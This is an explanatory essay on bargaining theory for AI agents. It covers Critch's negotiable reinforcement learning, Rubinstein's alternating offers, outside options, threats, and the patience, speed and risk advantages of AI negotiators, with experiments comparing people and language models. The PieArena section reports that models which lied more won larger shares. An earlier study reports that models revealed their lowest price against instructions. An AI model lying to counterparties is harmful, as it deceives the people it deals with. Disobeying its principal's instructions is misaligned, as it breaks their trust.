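In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what should replace a fixed weighted sum of utilities when two parties jointly own a machine and disagree about the world. His example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

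Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose instead that Alice gets all of it if it looks red and Bob gets all of it if it looks green. Each now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. No robot with fixed weights would follow it. Once the robot has seen the cake, its choice is the same whatever the colour. With a weight of r on Alice's utility and 1 − r on Bob's, it gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, and divides the cake in between. (Ties at exactly 1/3 and 2/3 do not help.)

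Critch proved that a Pareto-efficient policy must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and must shift the weights as evidence comes in:

new weight on Alice : new weight on Bob = w_A · P_A(evidence) : w_B · P_B(evidence)

P_A(evidence) is the probability, under Alice's beliefs, of the machine's observations given its actions. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, they become 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets the cake. In effect, the machine settles a bet between its owners. When the owners have the same beliefs, the weights stay constant and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017) present the same result in *Servant of Many Masters*, with treaties, joint ventures and contracts in mind.

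The theorem does not determine the starting weights, so the parties still have to bargain over them. Critch notes that giving one party everything is also Pareto-efficient. He assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and has already decided not to revise its own. Often, though, Bob should take Alice's confidence as a sign that she knows something he doesn't, and the bet would then lose its appeal.

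It is also unclear whether the bet is a real improvement. Alice and Bob together expect 54 from it, but giving the whole cake to one person produces 30 and dividing it produces 40. Their expectations add up to 54 only because at least one of them is badly mistaken about the odds. The policy is better for both ex ante, judged by their own beliefs, but it is certain to disappoint one of them ex post. The loser will then want to renegotiate, so the policy works only if it is binding.

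### What could a unit of utility mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent whose choices change with the wording of the question has no utility function, so it has no utility to compare with another agent's. If its choices are consistent, the unit of its utility is still as arbitrary as it is for a person, and how the agent was made does little to determine one.

Developers often train AI systems with a reward, a number that scores their behaviour. Rewards do not provide a common unit for comparing one system's gain with another's. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged, so systems with rewards from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 10 could make identical choices. A trained system also may not value outcomes in proportion to the rewards it received.

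A goal that comes from a prompt is even easier to rescale, because the principal can write that a deal is worth 1,000 points instead of 10. The principal can also tell its agent to bargain as if indifferent to risk. Having the agent learn its principal's utility from behaviour doesn't remove the problem, because people who know it is learning may act strategically. Critch lists this among the open problems for his approach.

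When agents trade on people's behalf, comparing the principals' gains makes more sense. For the folding bike, equal gains in dollars means a price of $70, halfway between the seller's $40 and the buyer's $100, whatever numbers are in the agents' prompts. Measuring gains in money is biased towards the rich, but dollars at least have a meaning outside the software.

An AI system that pursued goals of its own would have no principal whose gains could be compared instead. Pivato's rough comparisons rely on things like health and safety, and it isn't clear what would play that role for such a system. Two such systems could agree on a scale, but they would have to bargain over the scale instead of the money. Under the egalitarian solution, B gets $90.49 of the $100 on its original scale and $38.20 on a range scale, so the choice of scale is worth $52.29 to B.

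## How do offers, counteroffers and alternatives determine the split?

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled the offers and counteroffers that Nash had left out. In his model, two agents take turns making offers, and the only pressure to settle is that waiting leaves them worse off. Under fairly mild conditions, the model predicts a single outcome. It also shows that an agent's alternatives to a deal can affect the split greatly or not at all, depending on when the agent could use them.

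### Taking turns

A and B are dividing $100, and each wants as many dollars as it can get. A proposes a split. If B accepts, the game ends. If B refuses, it proposes a split in the next round, which A accepts or refuses, and they can keep alternating without limit. If they never agree, both get nothing. Each agent knows everything about the other, and earlier offers bind nobody.

An agent's discount factor, δ, is the fraction (between 0 and 1) of a deal's value that is left after one round of delay. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, $50 in the next round is worth $45 now.

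Any split can be the outcome of an ordinary equilibrium. For example, it is an equilibrium for A always to demand $70 and refuse anything less, and for B always to offer A $70 and refuse anything less than $30. But A's threat to refuse less than $70 is not credible. If B offered $69, A would do better to accept it than to wait a round for $70, which is worth only $63 now. Rubinstein therefore used a stricter test devised by the economist Reinhard Selten. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent would gain by deviating at any point in the game, including points that the agents never reach.

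Let x be the share A asks for when it proposes, and y the share B asks for when it proposes. A should offer B just enough to make B indifferent between accepting now and making its own proposal a round later:

1 − x = δ_B · y

B should treat A the same way:

1 − y = δ_A · x

The second equation gives y = 1 − δ_A · x. Putting this into the first gives 1 − x = δ_B − δ_A · δ_B · x, and so

x = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A · δ_B)

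If both discount factors are 0.9, x is 0.1/0.19, or 52.6%. A asks for $52.63 and offers B $47.37. By refusing, B could get $52.63 in the next round, but that is worth 0.9 × $52.63 = $47.37 now, so B has no reason to refuse. The $5.26 difference is A's advantage from going first. It shrinks towards zero as the rounds get shorter. (If one agent is more patient than the other, the more patient one gets more.)

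### Why there is one equilibrium and no delay

The two equations describe an equilibrium but do not rule out others. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that there are no others. The proof finds an upper and a lower limit on A's share and shows that the two are equal.

Start with the fact that A cannot get more than $100. When B proposes, A will therefore accept anything above $90, so B is sure of at least $10 in the next round. That is worth $9 now. B will refuse anything less than $9, which means A cannot get more than $91. From the other side, B cannot get more than $100 in the next round, which is worth $90 now. B will accept anything above $90, so A is sure of at least $10. The new limits of $10 and $91 can then replace the old ones of $0 and $100, and the same reasoning narrows them again:

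| Times repeated | A gets at least | A gets at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $100 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $91.00 |
| 2 | $18.10 | $83.71 |
| 10 | $46.23 | $58.39 |
| 25 | $52.36 | $52.88 |

Only $52.63 remains possible after every repetition. The last row also shows what A would get if the agents had to stop after 50 or 51 rounds. The agent that would make the last offer does slightly better, but with so many rounds the deadline hardly matters.

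A and B agree immediately because A knows exactly what B will accept and gains nothing by asking for more. If A did ask for more, B would refuse and offer A $47.37 in the next round, which is worth $42.63 to A now. The counteroffers they could make determine the split, even though neither makes one. If A did not know B's discount factor, it might ask for too much, which could delay agreement.

This result depends on how waiting costs are modelled and how finely the money can be divided. Suppose waiting costs each agent a fixed sum per round instead of a percentage. If A loses $1 a round and B loses $2, A gets the whole $100. If the costs are the other way round, A gets $1. If the costs are equal and small, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the agents refuse offers before they settle. Binmore and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that rational, fully informed agents must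 bargain efficiently. Any division can also be an equilibrium outcome if two agents are dividing a single dollar in whole cents and both have discount factors above 0.99.

### The Nash program

*Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) describes the Nash program as the research agenda that tries to connect models of the bargaining procedure, such as Rubinstein's, with axioms about the result, such as Nash's. Nash thought each approach should support the other. In practice, theorists look for a plausible bargaining procedure whose equilibrium is the split that a set of axioms picks out. If they find one, they learn when the axiomatic solution is a sensible prediction.

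Nash gave the first example in 1953, starting from the demand game, in which both agents state their demands at once and every efficient split is an equilibrium. He then supposed that the agents were slightly unsure which demands were compatible, so asking for more always raised the risk of getting nothing. Each agent increases its demand until a further 1% gain in utility would cut the chance of a deal by 1%. Both agents can be at that point only where a 1% gain for A means a 1% loss for B, which is where the product of their gains is largest. As the uncertainty shrinks, every equilibrium that leaves some chance of a deal approaches the Nash solution.

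Other solutions can also result from specific procedures. Hervé Moulin's model, which leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, uses an auction followed by a lottery, though it is debatable whether this counts as bargaining. The agents first bid probabilities for the right to propose. The loser may reject the winner's proposal and make its own, but if the winner accepts this counterproposal, it takes effect only with the probability that the winner bid. Suppose A's utility equals the dollars it receives, B's utility equals the square root of the dollars it receives, and both bid 61.8%. If A wins, B could reject A's offer and demand everything, with a 61.8% chance of getting it. So A must offer B 61.8% of B's maximum utility, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires.

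### Delay or breakdown?

The best-known result of the program connects Rubinstein's model to Nash's solution. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared two versions of alternating offers. In one, the agents settle because they dislike waiting. In the other, they don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a small risk that talks end permanently. In both versions, the split approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle in any one round becomes negligible, for instance because the time between offers shrinks.

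The version with breakdowns shows why. Suppose the risk-averse B's utility is the square root of its dollars, and a breakdown leaves both agents with nothing. If the risk of breakdown is 10% after each refusal, A proposes to keep $70.11, and B, on its turn, proposes to leave A $63.10. At a risk of 1%, the figures are $67.00 and $66.33. Going from A's proposal to B's multiplies A's utility by one minus the risk and divides B's utility by the same number, so the product of the agents' utility gains is the same under both proposals. The split with the largest product gives A $66.67. The two proposals lie on either side of that split and approach it as the risk falls.

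In the version with delay, the utilities must describe how each agent trades money against time, not how it chooses among gambles. If one agent is more patient than the other, the limit is the weighted Nash solution, with more weight on the more patient agent.

The two versions also need different disagreement points, and this matters for anyone applying Nash's formula. "What happens if they don't agree" could mean at least three things. In a strike, for example:

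- Income during the dispute is what each side receives while talks continue, such as strike pay.
- The breakdown outcome is what each side gets if some outside event ends the talks, such as the firm's main customer cancelling its order.
- An outside option is what a side can get by choosing to leave for good, such as the wages that the strikers could earn elsewhere.

Let r be A's discount rate, the speed at which waiting erodes value, and h the rate at which breakdowns occur. Let i be the value to A of its income during a dispute that never ended, and b its payoff after a breakdown. When offers follow one another quickly, A's disagreement utility is a weighted average:

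d_A = (r · i + h · b) / (r + h)

Outside options do not appear in the formula. Suppose A and B are equally patient, both value money in proportion to dollars, and B gets nothing without a deal. A has an alternative worth $30, and its share of the $100 depends on what kind of alternative it is:

| Where A's $30 comes from | Delay is the main cost | Breakdown is the main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Income during the dispute | $65 | $50 |
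| Payoff after a breakdown | $50 | $65 |
| Outside option | $50 | $50 |

If delay and breakdown matter equally, $30 after a breakdown gives A a disagreement utility of 15 and a share of $57.50.

The analysis so far takes income during the dispute as fixed, but it often depends on what the sides do, as when a union chooses each week whether to strike or work at the old wage. *Perfect equilibria in a negotiation model* treats each week of disagreement as its own game. If the sides are patient enough, such negotiations can have many equilibria, including wasteful ones in which agreement is delayed, even though both sides are rational and fully informed.

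### When an outside option matters

Economists modelling wage talks have often used the outside option as the disagreement point. If A and B are splitting $100 and A could get $30 elsewhere, this approach gives A $30 plus half of the remaining $70, or $65. In the model of alternating offers, the $30 does not affect the split, because A can expect $50 by staying. A's threat to leave for $30 is therefore not credible, and B can ignore it.

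If A could get $60 elsewhere, it would leave rather than accept $50, so B has to offer $60. But B does not have to offer more than that, because $60 is all that A would get by leaving. A ends up with $60 and B with $40. Splitting the difference would have given A $80. This result is known as the outside option principle: an alternative sets a floor under an agent's share, and it has no effect when the agent would have got more than the floor anyway. (If the two agents' alternatives add up to more than $100, they should part.)

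The principle depends on who can leave and when. In the standard model, an agent can opt out only after it has refused an offer, so the other side always has one last chance to persuade it to stay. Shaked found that if an agent can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, there are several equilibria, and "take it or I leave" is a credible threat in only some of them. He had in mind markets where traders make binding deals quickly over the telephone. Negotiating software could follow either rule, so the designers of a trading platform might shift bargaining power through a detail of the protocol that few users would notice.

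### What people do

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the outside option principle in a laboratory and found that it predicted deals well compared with the conventional method of treating the outside option as the disagreement point.

In *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues repeated the test with more extreme outside options on students in Oslo in 2021 and 2022. Pairs divided 80 units that shrank by 10% a round. Each student had an outside option of 20 or 60 units, which also shrank, and a student who used it left the other with nothing. When both had 20, the predicted share for the student who received the first offer was 47.4% of the total, and these students averaged 47% to 48%. Students who received the first offer and had an outside option of 60 averaged 70% to 75%, against a prediction of 75%.

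Other results from the same experiment fit the theory less well. When the first proposer had an outside option of 60 and the other student had one of 20, the theory predicts that the other student would settle for about a quarter, since any counteroffer would have had to match the proposer's outside option. Those students averaged 42% to 52%. Perhaps the proposer's outside option was less persuasive because the proposer had to wait for a counteroffer before leaving. Students also walked out in 26% of pairs when chance had assigned the outside options, and in 41% when students had earned them in a tedious coding task. The theory predicts no walkouts, and each one was a bargaining failure because it wasted at least a quarter of the amount being divided.

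Earlier experiments had found such waste too. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied patience, outside options, the risk of termination and who moved first. Outcomes were often inefficient, and the data largely refuted the theory's exact predictions. Players without an outside option asked for more than they should have. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a bigger difference. Binmore, Proulx and colleagues (1998) also found that people often missed efficient deals in a game with an outside option.

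People also gain less from a good disagreement point than theory predicts. When two agents value every additional dollar equally, nearly every bargaining solution implies that raising one agent's disagreement payoff by $1 raises its payoff from a deal by 50 cents. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) found that the actual effect was usually smaller, because people were drawn to an even split. The effect was weakest in the demand game, where each side must guess what the other will ask for. It came close to the predicted size only when people could exchange proposals freely and one of them would get more than half the total without a deal, so that an even split would have left that person worse off than no deal.

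Together, the experiments give much stronger support to the theory's predictions about which alternatives matter than to its predictions about exact shares or whether people will reach a deal.

### Choosing what happens if talks fail

So far the disagreement point has been given, but in Nash's 1953 model the agents determine it themselves. Before bargaining, each agent makes a binding announcement of what it will do if there is no deal. Together, the two announcements set the disagreement point from which the agents bargain. Nash proved that such a game always has an equilibrium, and that all of its equilibria lead to the same agreement.

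Suppose A and B would normally split the $100 evenly, but A finds a way to destroy $40 of B's property at a cost to itself of $10. If A commits to doing this unless they agree, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−10, −40). The surplus is now $150, so each agent gets $75 more than its disagreement payoff, which leaves A with $65 and B with $35. A gains $15 from the threat without carrying it out. When the agents can pay each other in money, such a threat helps the agent making it whenever carrying it out would cost the other agent more.

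The threat works only because A's announcement is binding. If A were still free to choose after talks failed, it would not spend $10 to hurt B for no gain. Knowing this, B could ignore the threat and get its $50.

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai introduced a later relative, the coco (cooperative-competitive) value, in 2013 for two-player games with side payments. It splits a game into a cooperative part and a competitive part, and a player's value is the sum of its results in the two. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, and they choose whatever makes it largest. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In the example, the cooperative part gives each agent $50. The competitive part gives A half the difference between −10 and −40, which is $15, and takes $15 from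 B. The result is again $65 and $35. Kalai and Kalai argued that the main solutions in which players choose their threats all give the same result in two-player games with side payments.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, objects that such a rule rewards agents for inventing worse ways to hurt one another. An agent that gained a costless option that its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid could demand $500 for not using it. The post traces the problem to one of the coco value's axioms, that having more actions available should never make a player worse off. Extra actions can hurt a player in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. He does worse with a steering wheel, because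 the opponent can insist that he swerve some of the time.

Diffractor tentatively suggests allowing only disagreement points at which each side does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing. A's threat to spend $10 on damage would fail this test, and the split would go back to $50 each. But there are usually many such points and no obvious way to choose among them. If the damage cost A nothing, for instance, both doing it and not doing it would pass the test.

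One reply to the post questions whether threats can be excluded this way. An agent that fixes its whole policy in advance, and is known to stick to it, may do best to adopt the harmful threat because others will then give in. Another reply proposes using what actually happens when talks break down. This is realistic, but when agents reach agreement, nobody finds out what the conflict would have looked like.

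## Do patience, risk tolerance and speed favour AI agents?

In the model of alternating offers, an agent gets a larger share the less it would lose by refusing the other side's offer. It loses less if it is patient, can make a counteroffer quickly, or is less averse to the risk of a breakdown. Software seems to have all three advantages over a person. In theory each can be worth a lot of money, but it's less clear that they belong to the agent, or that they last once the other side has an AI agent too.

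### Patience

Suppose A and B are dividing $100, A's discount factor is 0.99 and B's is 0.9. If A makes the first offer, Rubinstein's formula gives it a share of

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.1 / 0.109

which is $91.74. Going first has little to do with it, since A still gets $90.83 if B opens. A round of delay costs B ten times as large a fraction of a deal as it costs A, so B settles for about a tenth of what A gets.

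| A's discount factor (B's is 0.9) | A's share if A opens |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | $52.63 |
| 0.95 | $68.97 |
| 0.99 | $91.74 |
| 0.999 | $99.11 |

The split depends mostly on the ratio between the two agents' losses from delay. If A's discount factor is 0.999 and B's is 0.99, neither loses much by waiting a round, but A still gets $90.99 of the $100.

*Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) tested whether patience has this effect on people by creating differences in patience artificially. Pairs of people bargained by alternating offers in a single session. Each refusal delayed payment by a week for one person and a month for the other, and both knew who faced which delay. Each refusal also carried a 25% chance of ending the game. The people who faced the shorter delay got better terms, as the theory predicts.

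The advantage was much smaller when everyone had to wait an extra week for any payment, so nobody could be paid immediately. In another version, both people faced weekly delays, but one always had to wait an extra week. That person did better, although the extra week should make no difference under constant discounting. The other person did worse because they could get money today and were reluctant to put it off. An AI agent without this bias towards immediate payment would have its largest advantage over people who could be paid immediately.

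The evidence is weaker for patience as a personal trait. Kim and colleagues measured some participants' patience and found no robust link with how they bargained. They also cite an earlier experiment by Paola Manzini, in which people who learned their opponent's measured discount factor did not respond to it. So people react to a cost of delay that they can see, but an agent that is privately patient may gain nothing from its patience.

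### Speed

Rubinstein's rounds all last equally long. Suppose instead that after refusing an offer, A needs t_A seconds to make a counteroffer and B needs t_B. Let r_A and r_B stand for their impatience, the fraction of a deal's value that each loses per second. For short waits, the discount factors are then roughly

δ_A = 1 − r_A · t_A and δ_B = 1 − r_B · t_B

Put these into Rubinstein's formula, (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A · δ_B). The numerator becomes r_B · t_B. The denominator becomes r_A · t_A + r_B · t_B, minus a product of the two terms that is negligible when the waits are short. A's share therefore approaches

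r_B · t_B / (r_A · t_A + r_B · t_B)

If A and B are equally impatient, and A answers in one second while B takes nine, A gets 9/(1 + 9), or 90%. A would get the same share if both answered equally fast and A were nine times more patient.

This depends heavily on B being unable to answer faster. If B uses bargaining software that also answers in one second, the split becomes even again.

The formula also assumes that only counteroffers take time, and that B can accept an offer at once. Suppose instead that B needs nine seconds to give any answer, yes or no. Those nine seconds have already passed when B chooses, so if it refuses, it waits only the one second that A takes to reply. If A refuses, it has to wait nine seconds for B's reply. This reverses the advantage, and A gets 10%. A slow bureaucracy that can't be hurried may therefore do well against a fast machine.

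The advantage of speed also depends on how much delay costs. If B loses 5% a year by waiting, a nine-second delay on a $10 share costs it less than a millionth of a dollar. When money comes in whole cents, costs that small no longer determine the split. Speed is a serious advantage only when a few seconds' delay loses an agent a significant amount, for instance because the talks could break down at any moment. Suppose there is a 1% chance each second that a rival buyer ends the talks and leaves both agents with nothing. A faces one second of this risk each time it refuses an offer, while B faces nine. A then gets $90.45 if it makes the first offer and both agents care only about average dollars.

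### Risk tolerance

When A's utility equals its dollars and B's is the square root of its dollars, Nash's solution gives B only a third of the $100. At an even split, another dollar would raise A's utility by 2% but B's by only 1%, so A is willing to run twice as large a risk of breakdown to get it. As A's share grows, another dollar adds a smaller percentage to A's utility and a larger one to B's. The two percentages are equal, at 1.5%, when A gets $66.67 and B gets $33.33.

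The more risk-averse player also gets the smaller share in a quite different model, from *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020). In that model, both players simultaneously choose how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk of a breakdown.

Alvin Roth and Uriel Rothblum found an exception in 1982, when the possible agreements are gambles that could leave an agent worse off than no deal. Suppose A and B can build a machine worth $100 that only one of them can own, and B must put in $25. They can negotiate only the chance, q, that B wins the machine in a draw. Without a deal, B keeps its $25 and A has nothing.

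If B were risk-neutral, Nash's solution would maximize (1 − q)(q − 0.25), which gives B a 62.5% chance. With square-root utility, keeping the $25 is worth 5 to B and winning is worth 10, so B gains from the draw only if its chance is above 50%. Nash's solution then maximizes (1 − q)(q − 0.5) and gives B a 75% chance. A has to offer better odds because B's caution makes walking away more attractive. In B's position, a risk-neutral AI agent would do worse than a cautious person.

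### Whose patience is it?

The principal bears the harm from a delay in bargaining, even though an AI agent can itself wait for weeks almost unaffected. Someone who has to sell a house before the next mortgage payment is under the same pressure whether she or an agent does the haggling, so an agent that faithfully represents her is as impatient as she is.

She could instead tell her agent to bargain as if she were in no hurry. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that in supply-chain negotiations, the patience written into the agents' prompts influenced the split more than any other factor. Suppose both principals have a true discount factor of 0.9. If A's agent bargains with a setting of 0.99 and B's side believes it, A's share rises from $52.63 to $91.74. But if B's principal uses the same setting, the agent that opens gets $50.25. Neither side has gained much, and if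 the agents hold out against each other, each round of delay still reduces the deal's value to their principals by 10%.

Risk tolerance similarly depends on the principal. A company whose agents conduct ten thousand small negotiations can focus on the average result because an occasional breakdown hardly matters, but a person selling her only house has to worry about that one negotiation failing. The company's advantage comes from its size, and it would have the same advantage with human negotiators. An AI agent doesn't make a breakdown any less painful for the homeowner, though it might hide how much she fears one.

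Training can also make an agent a weaker bargainer. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with several small OpenAI models in a sale where the seller's lowest acceptable price was $225,000. Human pairs settled at around $230,000, the middle of the range that suited both sides. GPT-4.1-mini drifted to $225,000 whichever side it was on, and several models playing the seller often revealed their lowest price early, against instructions. Once an agent has revealed that price, patience helps it very little. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites work in which people exploited language models through sheer persistence, which would be surprising if software always had the advantage in patience.

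### People compared with language models

The most direct comparison is *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which business students negotiated with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. The two sides exchanged free-form messages for up to six rounds, and neither knew the other's alternative to a deal. When they bargained over the price of a property, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%, over 68 sessions. GPT-5's lead was statistically significant both with and without extra software that tracked the student's likely preferences and planned the next move.

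The students did better in a second exercise, which involved negotiating a job offer with several terms. Across 40 sessions, they took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%, but the difference was not significant. The students had just received coaching in this kind of negotiation. About 8% of the sessions in each exercise ended without a deal.

Patience and speed, as the theory defines them, can't explain GPT-5's lead on price, because payoffs depended only on the final terms and didn't shrink with time. The students always sold and GPT-5 always bought, so their roles may explain part of the gap. Skill at haggling, which may include bluffing, most likely explains the rest. When Zhu and colleagues matched models against one another, a model that lied more than its opponent tended to get a slightly larger share. Some models lied far more when price was the only issue, a setting in which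 the other side can't check most claims about costs or rival quotes.

Skill also affected how much there was to share. In another job negotiation, 23 pairs of students captured an average of 87.4% of the largest possible joint gain. Two copies of GPT-5 captured 96.0%, while two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 captured 80.0%, or 90.3% with the extra software. Newer models have overtaken these models, so the figures may understate what AI agents can now do.

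*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind, compared people with two kinds of AI agent in a trading game. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values for the other colours, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. Players took turns proposing swaps, with nine proposals in all. After 216 people had played 144 games, the researchers replayed the same starting positions with language models and with Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game. They updated their estimates of the other players' values after every response and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves.

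Groups of Bayesian agents captured 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, people captured 59% and the best language-model agents captured 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42% to 45% across the versions of the game.

People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often offered more than it requested, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused, but they lost little by pushing hard, because each refusal used up only one of nine turns and chips didn't lose value over time.

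The experiment never mixed the groups, so it doesn't show whether an AI agent would beat a person. Qian and colleagues expect that tougher opponents could exploit GPT-4o's generosity. A Bayesian agent might also do worse against people, because it assumes others will accept any trade that leaves them better off, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

Being a machine doesn't seem to help a bargainer much. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues studied a game in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and found that people generally treated algorithms and humans alike. An AI agent that demanded $92 of the $100 because its discount factor justified that share would probably get the same response as a person who made the same demand.

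People who are outmatched can have their own AI agent negotiate for them, which would remove most of the speed gap and perhaps some of the skill gap, but not everyone will want to. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* describes a study of more than 200 people who preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, even though they got better results when the AI negotiated for them.

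## How does private information prevent deals that would benefit both sides?

Suppose a seller who has no costs faces a buyer whose value for the item is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The buyer knows the value and the seller doesn't. The seller names one price, which the buyer can take or leave. At a price of p dollars the chance of a sale is (100 − p)/100, so the seller's average revenue is

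p · (100 − p) / 100

The seller's average profit is largest at p = 50, where it is $25. Half of the possible buyers then go without the item, although each of them values it more than the seller does. Those buyers have the lowest values, so the lost sales account for only a quarter of the surplus, or $12.50 out of an average of $50. A lower price would sell the item more often, but the seller would earn less on average because every buyer who would have paid $50 would also get the discount.

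The waste disappears if the buyer makes the offer instead. The buyer offers one cent, and the seller, whose cost is known, accepts. So a secret on one side does not make waste unavoidable. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) sets out conditions under which waste is unavoidable when both sides have secrets.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible item. It has six conditions:

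- Private, independent values. Each side knows what the item is worth to itself but knows only the odds for the other side, and neither value is evidence about the other.
- Overlapping ranges. The seller's cost can fall anywhere in one interval and the buyer's value anywhere in another, and the intervals overlap. A deal may or may not be worthwhile.
- Risk neutrality. Both sides care only about their average gain in money.
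- Voluntary participation. Once it knows its own value, neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outside subsidy. The seller receives no more than the buyer pays.
- Self-interested reporting. Each side says whatever serves it best, given how the other behaves.

Under these conditions, no procedure, whether haggling, sealed bids or mediation, has an equilibrium in which the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. In any procedure, the two sides could instead tell a mediator their values and let the mediator play their strategies for them. If one side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original procedure. To prove the result, it is therefore enough to show that no mediator can arrange every worthwhile sale while giving both sides a reason to be honest.

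The result can fail when its conditions don't hold. The ranges of possible costs and values must overlap. If the seller's cost is between $0 and $40 and the buyer's value is between $60 and $100, a fixed price of $50 always works. The ranges also must not have gaps. Suppose the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3. A fixed price of $2 then produces a sale whenever one is worthwhile, but the result holds again if there is even a small chance of amounts in between. If participation is not voluntary, efficient procedures exist that need no subsidy, but some participants expect to lose. The private information must also be about values. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, point out that if the two sides are unsure only of each other's patience, they can trade at a price between their known values.

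### Why honesty costs too much

Ausubel and colleagues give a short proof. Let s be the seller's cost and b the buyer's value. A mediator asks for both numbers and arranges a sale if b is greater than s. To give both sides a reason to report honestly, the mediator charges the buyer s and gives the seller b. The buyer's report then affects whether there is a sale but not what the buyer pays, and the buyer wants a sale exactly when its value is above s. The same reasoning applies to the seller, so both report honestly, and each gains b − s. Their combined gain is 2(b − s), but the sale creates a surplus of only b − s. The mediator has to cover the difference, since it collects s and pays out b.

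Entry fees cannot cover the mediator's shortfall. A fee that depended on an agent's report would give the agent a reason to lie, so the fee has to be the same whatever the agent reports, and it can't exceed what an agent with the least to gain expects to get. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A buyer with a value of 0 never trades, and neither does a seller with a cost of 1, so neither would pay any fee. The surplus from trade averages 1/6, but the two sides together need an average of 2/6 to report honestly, which leaves the mediator short by 1/6. When the ranges of values and costs overlap only in part, the mediator can charge a fee, but it never covers the whole shortfall.

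A different payment scheme doesn't help. In any procedure that makes honesty each agent's best choice and arranges every worthwhile sale, an agent with a given value gains the same amount on average as it does here, apart from a fixed fee.

### How much can the two sides save?

Since some worthwhile sales must fail, the best procedure gives up the ones that matter least. In the example with values from 0 to 1, a sale creates b − s, but it also has a cost in incentives. Buyers with higher values could pose as a buyer with value b, and keeping them honest costs 1 − b. Keeping lower-cost sellers honest costs s. The sales can pay for themselves only if, on average,

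(b − s) − (1 − b) − s ≥ 0

which means that b − s must average at least 1/2. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the average would be only 1/3. Now suppose sales go ahead only when the gap is at least g. The average gap is then g + (1 − g)/3, which reaches 1/2 when g is 1/4. Sales happen with a probability of 9/32, so the surplus averages 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64. That is about 84% of the full 1/6. The procedure loses 44% of the worthwhile sales, but only the ones with small gains.

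A simple auction reaches this limit. In the double auction of the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, from *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, both sides submit sealed prices. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade halfway between the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium with these strategies:

seller asks (2/3) · s + 1/4

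buyer bids (2/3) · b + 1/12

For the buyer, the seller's asking price is equally likely to be anything from 1/4 to 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid p slightly, it wins some extra sales, each worth b − p, but it pays half the increase on every sale it would have made anyway. The two effects balance when b − p = (p − 1/4)/2, which confirms the bid above. The bid reaches the asking price exactly when b − s is at least 1/4.

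For example, if values range from $0 to $100 and the item is worth $60 to the buyer and $40 to the seller, the buyer bids $48.33 and the seller asks $51.67. They miss a gain of $20 because the buyer bids less than the item is worth to it and the seller asks for more. The auction also has much worse equilibria. If every seller asks $100 and every buyer bids $0, no one trades, and no one can gain by changing only their own price.

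Other procedures do worse than the best one, but not always by much:

| Procedure | Average surplus | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale (impossible) | 1/6 | 100% |
| Double auction, best equilibrium | 9/64 | 84% |
| Coin toss for who makes a single final offer | 1/8 | 75% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximizes its own profit | 1/12 | 50% |

The broker does worst because it arranges a sale only when the gap is at least 1/2.

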